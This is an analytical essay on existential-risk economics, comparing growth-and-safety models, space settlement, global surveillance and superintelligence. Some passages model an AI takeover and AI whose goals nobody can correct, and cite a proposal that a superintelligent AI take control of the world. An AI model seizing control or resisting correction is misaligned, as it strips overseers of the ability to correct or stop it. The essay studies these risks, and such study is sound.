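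Ten years of free progress adds less than one percentage point to the chance of survival, while the failure of ten countries to cooperate lowers it by about 55 points. Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that faster progress makes survival more likely, the quality of policy matters far more than speed.

In the model, faster growth also makes the planner more careful now, because people who expect to be richer later have more to lose. This helps only once spending on safety has begun.

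All this applies to a balanced acceleration, in which safety technology speeds up as much as everything else. If safety technology lags, as in the earlier (1 + t)^k example, an acceleration can eliminate any chance of permanent survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world in their model safer.

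2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, draws the stronger conclusion that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But faster growth can't help people escape a risk that rises with each advance, and it can help them escape other risks only if further growth leads to safety.

### When the step itself is dangerous

Spending less time at each level doesn't reduce transition risks. Suppose the future holds a fixed series of dangerous experiments, each with its own chance of ending humanity. Doing them sooner changes the date of a possible catastrophe but not its probability.

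The speed of progress affects total risk if experiments interact. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. If ζ is 1 and policy never changes, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years needed to make the same advances, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. This could happen if people running several experiments at once had less time to learn from each. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total.

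Good policy makes speed less harmful. Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the main example. The planner spends more when yearly risk is higher, and the same spending covers all the experiments under way. Halving the risk from each of two experiments may require halving consumption twice if they happen one after the other, but only once if they happen together. This works only for nonrival defences such as wastewater testing, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula exaggerates the effect.

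In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what growth rate would minimise total risk, and conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In passages that 2PM quotes, they explain that this rate may be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but is positive as long as there is any state risk.

If ζ is 2 and policy stays the same, doubling the speed halves total state risk and doubles total transition risk, so the combined risk is lowest at the speed where the two are equal. If state risk is now four times transition risk, the world should move twice as fast, and if the ratio is reversed, half as fast. Most of the risk in Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from technologies that don't exist yet, above all advanced AI. If the danger lies mainly in introducing them, his estimate supports slowing down.

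### Stopping

Complete stagnation would avoid every later transition risk. Slowing down would only delay these risks, because the same experiments would still happen eventually. Ending growth would also lower the hazard, as readers of the 2019 draft objected, since no new dangerous technologies would appear. But existing arsenals and knowledge would remain.

If technology stagnates and the yearly risk stays at 0.1 percent, catastrophe is eventually certain. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, continued growth leaves a 65 percent chance of never having a catastrophe, but it raises the yearly risk before lowering it. Stopping technology in 2024 would therefore keep the cumulative risk lower for more than 250 years before growth became the safer choice. People who care mostly about the next few generations could reasonably prefer stagnation.

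The case for growth also disappears if γ is too low. With a γ of 0.7, the hazard under continued growth settles at 0.3 percent a year, which gives civilisation an average of about 333 more years from then on. Catastrophe is still certain eventually if growth stops when the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, but the average rises to about 1,000 years.

Slow growth may not be enough for survival either. If technology grew as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, survival in the main example would require k to be above 5. With linear growth, people would get richer so slowly that the hazard would fall only in inverse proportion to the fifth root of time, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. In this model, exponential growth, which Torres treated as the source of the problem, is one way to escape it.

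### Russian roulette

The economist Charles Jones reached a different conclusion about growth in a 2016 model that he compared to Russian roulette. In the model, each proportional improvement in technology carries the same chance of killing everyone, and existing technology is safe. When γ is above 1, the best policy is to improve technology up to a certain level and then stop forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that how fast people reach that level doesn't affect the total risk.

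The stopping point depends on how much people value life relative to consumption. If a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for 2024, people would accept at most a 0.25 percent chance of extinction for a 1 percent rise in consumption. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, so they accept a smaller chance of extinction for the same percentage rise.

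If each 1 percent of growth carries a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, people should stop pursuing growth when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. The table gives results for three values of γ, calculated from the rule and not taken from Jones.

| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Chance of extinction on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403-fold | 45% |
| 1.5 | 4-fold | 13% |
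| 2 | 2.2-fold | 8% |

Jones's 2024 paper on AI uses essentially the same model of danger. According to *AI acceleration* in Faster, please!, he found that people with a realistic dislike of risk should be very cautious about developing AI for economic gain alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk. He made an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does.

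For example, suppose people discount the future at 1 percent a year and have a 1 percent yearly chance of dying. Halving their chance of dying would raise the value of their remaining lives by a third. On that basis alone, they should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25 percent in exchange. This treats extinction as no worse than the death of everyone now alive. That may be wrong because, as Growiec and Prettner note, humanity can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from extinction.

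### How much AI risk is growth worth?

Growiec and Prettner study AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They compare a world without an AI takeover, in which consumption grows 1.75 percent a year forever, with one in which AI makes the important decisions and growth may reach 30 percent. Unlike Jones, they allow for a catastrophe long after the AI arrives.

They break the probability of doom into four parts: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them later (p₄). The total is

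p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each part has a probability of one half, the total is about 19 percent. The paper uses the formula to illustrate experts' guesses and makes no forecast of its own.

In the main case, γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. The planner would develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would develop the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

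These thresholds depend heavily on how far people's consumption is assumed to exceed the level at which life stops being worth living. The results in Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which in the model makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner value a year of life at four times a year's consumption, close to a published estimate of five for the United States. With a ratio of four and everything else unchanged, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 21 percent chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 53 years. Their claim that almost no risk is tolerable therefore doesn't follow from a realistic γ alone.

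Their conclusion about spending is more robust. They calculate that, if γ is 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With the lower value of life, people should still be willing to give up about 75 percent. By comparison, they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

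| Model | Where the danger comes from | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2016 | Each new step in technology | Stop at a certain level if γ is above 1 |
| Jones, 2024 | Developing AI | Be cautious, unless AI lengthens lives |
| Growiec and Prettner | AI that takes over | Accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in the main case |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, main model | The current level of technology | Keep growing and spend a rising share on safety |

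Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that grows with the economy. In one version, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so it grows only linearly when consumption grows exponentially. If consumption grows at 30 percent a year and the hazard rises by 0.03 percentage points a year from zero, humanity survives for about 72 years on average. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept this growth only if the hazard rose extremely slowly.

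The Kuznets curve never turns down in this version because nobody responds to the danger. The AI's goals became fixed before anyone knew that growth was risky, and people can no longer change them. Wealth makes a society safer only while someone who values safety can decide how to spend it. Growiec and Prettner expect the curve to return if the AI accepts correction.

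## What could stop the rise in risk?

The hazard might stop rising even if societies never spend much more on safety. Technology could reach its limits, a smaller disaster could interrupt its progress, or humanity could spread so widely that no single disaster could reach everyone. Governments could restrict access to dangerous tools, or more capable minds could learn to handle them. Permanent survival is possible only if the remedy keeps the cumulative hazard finite. A remedy that only holds the hazard constant delays catastrophe, possibly for a very long time.

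### A ceiling on technology

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. On a plateau, technology reaches a level it can't advance past. A plateau would end transition risk, because nobody would be introducing new technology, but state risks would remain. Bostrom calls a world "permanently vulnerable" if it has a dangerous technology, can't develop any protection against it and never loses the ability to use it.

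In the backlog model, a ceiling means that no new dangers arrive, so survival depends on whether people can control the existing ones. Suppose 20 unmanaged dangers remain, each with a 0.01 percent chance per year of destroying humanity, and people bring one under control every 25 years. Controlling all 20 then takes 500 years, and the chance of permanent survival is about 59 percent. If one of the 20 can never be controlled, the chance of permanent survival is zero, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 2,200 years. If people control none of them, it reaches 50 percent after 347 years.

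The height of the ceiling matters too. If the hazard doubles every ten years until it reaches a ceiling of 0.32 percent a year, as in the earlier example, people who survive until then face even odds of catastrophe over the next 217 years. If the ceiling comes 20 years later, the hazard is four times as high, and those who survive until then face even odds over the next 54 years.

Danger could also keep growing after invention stops, because existing equipment might keep getting cheaper and more people could afford it. But people could still build more of the defences they already knew how to make.

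Governments could try to impose a ceiling, but Bostrom thinks a general halt is unrealistic because inventive activity would have to stop almost everywhere. He would also count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A natural ceiling might not last. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) consider it unlikely that civilisation will stay broadly as it is into the distant future, especially because of slow astronomical changes. If the ceiling were too low for people to leave Earth, those changes would eventually end the species, even if it had dealt with every danger it had created.

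### Disasters that halt progress

Shovelain and Turchin suggest that technological danger may limit itself. Technology can probably cause smaller catastrophes before larger ones, so a smaller one might stop progress before anybody is able to kill everyone. They define a smaller global catastrophe as one that halts technological progress without causing extinction. They also cite an estimate by Willard Wells that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones. If that ratio holds, there is still a 25 to 33 percent chance that the first catastrophe causes extinction.

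Whether civilisation recovers from a collapse matters a great deal for existential risk, because a permanent collapse also counts as an existential catastrophe. Survivors might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the easily accessible resources, a possibility that Nell Watson calls a "W-risk". Shovelain and Turchin say that whether civilisation recovers doesn't matter for their purposes.

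If civilisation recovers, it will probably face the same dangers again. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if these bombs caused total collapse, survivors would remember the method and pass it on. If they forgot it, their descendants would rediscover it once they resumed studying nuclear physics. Weapons that survived the collapse could also keep the world in danger after people had lost the ability to make new ones.

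Suppose each round of progress ends in a catastrophe that has a 25 percent chance of being fatal, and survivors always rebuild. Humanity would have a 42 percent chance of getting through three rounds and about a 6 percent chance of getting through ten. Even if each round took a thousand years, humanity would last only about 4,000 years on average.

Humanity can survive repeated catastrophes indefinitely only if people learn from them quickly enough. If the chance that a catastrophe is fatal to humanity starts at 25 percent and halves each time, the chance of surviving all of them is about 58 percent. But people might forget these lessons during a long recovery, and a disaster that destroys laboratories may also destroy records.

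Smaller disasters could also fail to stop progress in time. Shovelain and Turchin warn that if the number of dangerous actors grows very quickly, several smaller catastrophes could happen at once and add up to a global one. For example, many people might release different viruses that humanity could survive individually but not together. The self-limiting effect is therefore weakest when technology spreads fastest, as it does in the existential risk singularity.

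### Spreading to other worlds

Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways for something to survive indefinitely: "being many or being smart". Natural selection relies on numbers, but a single civilisation has to rely on intelligence. If humanity founded settlements that could survive without Earth, it could rely on numbers as well.

A simple model from probability theory shows how much this could help. Suppose each settlement fails at a rate of d per year and founds new ones at a rate of b per year, and that what happens to one settlement doesn't affect the others. Let q be the probability that a line begun by one settlement eventually dies out. The first thing to happen is either that the settlement fails, with probability d/(b + d), or that it founds another, with probability b/(b + d). In the second case there are two lines, and both have to die out. Therefore

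q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b. If settlements fail at least as fast as they found new ones (d ≥ b), the line is certain to die out. If b is larger than d, the probability that it dies out is d/b. With ten settlements at the start, all ten lines have to die out, and the probability of that is (d/b)¹⁰.

The table uses a failure rate of 0.1 percent a year, which gives a settlement an average life of a thousand years.

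| New settlements per existing settlement | Chance of dying out, starting with one | Chance of dying out, starting with ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 100% | 100% |
| 0.11% a year | 91% | 39% |
| 0.2% a year | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% a year | 20% | 1 in 10 million |

In this model, humanity can survive forever even though the risk to any one settlement never falls. As the number of settlements grows, the risk that they all fail shrinks fast enough that its total over all time is finite.

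The model assumes there is always room for more settlements, but humanity might not need very many. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that permanent survival is possible even if the number of independent copies grows only logarithmically with time. Suppose each settlement has a 10 percent chance of failing in any century, and the survivors replace the lost ones before the next century begins. If humanity keeps two settlements for the first thousand years, four until year 10,000, six until year 100,000, and so on, the chance of permanent survival is about 90 percent. After nearly a million years, there are still only eight settlements.

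#### Dangers that settlements share

These results depend on the settlements' risks being independent. If one danger has a 0.01 percent chance per year of destroying all the settlements at once, the chance of permanent survival is zero, however many there are. The chance that all of them are gone reaches 50 percent within about 6,930 years, the same as for a single planet with that hazard.

Early settlements would share many dangers with Earth. A Mars base that needed spare parts from Earth would fail soon after Earth did, and visitors could bring an engineered disease with them. Hostile artificial intelligence or self-replicating machines might be able to travel anywhere people could. Settlers would also take their technology with them, and distance would not protect them from their own mistakes. If the failure rate in the 0.2 percent row of the table doubled every twenty years everywhere,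 it would match the founding rate after twenty years and then exceed it.

With a 0.2 percent chance each year, Earth would take 500 years on average to found its first independent settlement. That would be too late if the danger on Earth were doubling every ten years.

#### War between settlements

Torres argued in 2018 that spreading into space could make humanity less safe. People on distant worlds would develop different cultures and political systems, and eventually become different species. No central government could keep the peace, because messages and police forces would take years to travel between stars. Civilisations might have weapons capable of destroying one another and little reason to trust one another, so each could be tempted to strike first. Torres worried about enormous suffering as well as extinction, and concluded that people should delay colonising space.

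The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of settlements. Suppose that each pair of settlements has a one in a million chance per year of starting a war that destroys everyone. Ten settlements make 45 pairs, and the hazard rate is 0.0045 percent a year. A hundred settlements make 4,950 pairs, which raises the rate to about 0.5 percent a year, and the chance of extinction reaches 50 percent after 140 years. In this case, settling space would make the danger grow exponentially instead of protecting people from it.

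But the assumption that any war would destroy everyone is extreme. The distances that make policing difficult also make it hard to attack hundreds of worlds, and most settlements might be able to reach only their neighbours. If wars destroyed one or two settlements at a time, humanity could survive by founding new ones faster than it lost them. Torres gives a good reason to expect settlements to fail at a higher rate, but doesn't prove that this rate would exceed the rate of founding.

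### Restricting access

People could also reduce the hazard on Earth by limiting who has dangerous technology and what they can do with it. Bostrom favours some limited measures of this kind. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous germs, and researchers could avoid work that would make uranium easier to enrich.

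Bostrom thinks such measures would cover only some dangers and might be temporary. He argues that the world would need much stronger policing and global governance to protect itself against black balls in general. He doubts that changing people's motives instead would help much against weapons that individuals could use. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Halving their number might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 percent.

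That figure is low because he is so uncertain about how many attackers a catastrophe would require. If the number could be anywhere from one to a thousand, with each doubling equally likely, the range covers about ten doublings. Halving the residual therefore protects people only in the one-tenth of cases where the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. If the range runs from one to a million, it covers about twenty doublings, and the reduction is 5 percent.

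#### Watching everyone

Bostrom describes an extreme form of preventive policing that he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI programs analyse the recordings and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output.

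Surveillance wouldn't stop governments from using dangerous weapons themselves, and one state that refused to watch its citizens could leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom therefore argues that some dangers would also require a global authority able to compel states to cooperate. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union both understood the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

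Bostrom also doubts that the world could wait until a black ball appeared before building a surveillance system. Building one would take years, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and somebody might post instructions for misusing it the next, leaving hours or days to respond. Governments could build a system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to switch the rest on.

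Shovelain and Turchin propose a similar system. It would license a limited number of actors to use dangerous technology, enforce safety rules and cover the whole Earth, along with any colonies in space. They suggest three ways it could come about:

- A superintelligent AI could take control of the world.
- States could give more power to the United Nations or a new committee, perhaps after smaller disasters had shown them the danger.
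- One country could use a technological advantage to dominate the others, in a process that might look like a world war.

They consider the superintelligent AI the best candidate, while accepting that creating it would be very risky.

In the model, how much a control system helps depends on whether it limits the number of actors or only stops most of their attempts to cause a catastrophe. If the number of actors doubles every two years and the police prevent 99 percent of catastrophes, the hazard returns to its original level after about 13 years. Preventing 99.99 percent delays that return by another 13 years. A strict limit on the number of actors would stop the hazard from growing, but the remaining actors would still pose a constant hazard, so catastrophe would eventually be certain.

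#### When the controllers are the danger

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and allow an intolerant majority to persecute people with unpopular beliefs. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group took it over, no independent country would remain to show that anything better was possible. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

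Permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so a control system can reduce the risk of extinction while increasing total existential risk. Suppose it lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent but adds a 0.5 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. If tyranny didn't change the risk of extinction, the cumulative chance of extinction would take about 1,390 years to reach 50 percent, instead of 139. But the total yearly risk of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.5 percent to 0.55 percent.

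The controllers might also keep the weapons they denied to everyone else. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could hold a nuclear arsenal to deter any state that tried to break away. And rulers with the power to prevent disasters might not use it well. Governments can already tax pollution, for example, but many subsidise fossil fuels instead.

Ćirković adds that repression could create more of the people it is supposed to stop. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, and he recommends opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising their followers.

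The effect is plausible, but a novel can't show how common it is. It would also have to be very strong to cancel the benefits of effective policing. If surveillance stopped 99 percent of attacks but led to ten times as many would-be attackers, the number of successful attacks would still fall by 90 percent.

Bostrom offers two replies to the worry about tyranny. A surveillance system could require several independent organisations to approve access to the recordings, and show officials only what they needed to see. And if a crisis would lead governments to build such a system anyway, a more careful one built in calmer times might be less dangerous. These safeguards might reduce the yearly chance of tyranny, but they would have to keep working for as long as people knew how to make the weapons.

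### Better minds

Perhaps people could deal with more dangers if they were more intelligent. In the December 2009 article, Verdoux argued that pursuing enhancement technologies is a moral imperative, despite being pessimistic about the future and considering historical progress an illusion.

One argument Torres later gave for creating superintelligence is that it might have a different range of concepts and so recognise dangers beyond human understanding. This is a reason to want superintelligence, but it doesn't show that such dangers exist or that anyone could do something about them.

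*The case for radically enhancing humanity* concedes that cognitive and moral enhancement are quite speculative, but argues that the situation this century is serious enough to consider them anyway. Enhancement may also be slow. If it meant selecting or altering embryos, the children would need at least twenty years to grow up and start working on the problem, during which a hazard that doubled every ten years would quadruple.

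Enhancement could also help attackers as much as defenders. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, if enhancement doubled an attacker's chance of completing each step, a ten-step attack would become about a thousand times as likely to succeed. Inventors would become more capable too, so new dangers might arrive faster. Moral enhancement could offset some of the added risk, but only if it reached the people most likely to cause harm.

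#### A single large gamble

Superintelligence would be a more drastic remedy, and it is also one of the main dangers on Bostrom's list. Building it means accepting a transition risk in the hope of removing state risks. Suppose the yearly risk from everything else is 0.1 percent, and superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity when people first build it but otherwise removes all other risk forever. Building it immediately would give humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving permanently, compared with no chance if people never build it. However, humanity would be more likely to survive the next hundred years without it.

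Waiting could be better than either option. If safety research reduces the 10 percent risk by 2 percent of its value each year, the best time to build is after about 37 years, and the chance of permanent survival rises to nearly 92 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its value each year, the best time is after about 23 years, and the chance is nearly 97 percent. These calculations assume that everyone can wait, but if several companies or countries are racing, the least cautious may decide when to build.

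They also assume that a successful superintelligence removes all other risk. If it only lowered the yearly risk to 0.01 percent, catastrophe would still be certain eventually. And if it warned of dangers that no human could understand, people could not check what it said. They would need some other way to establish that it was trustworthy before they could safely act on the warnings.
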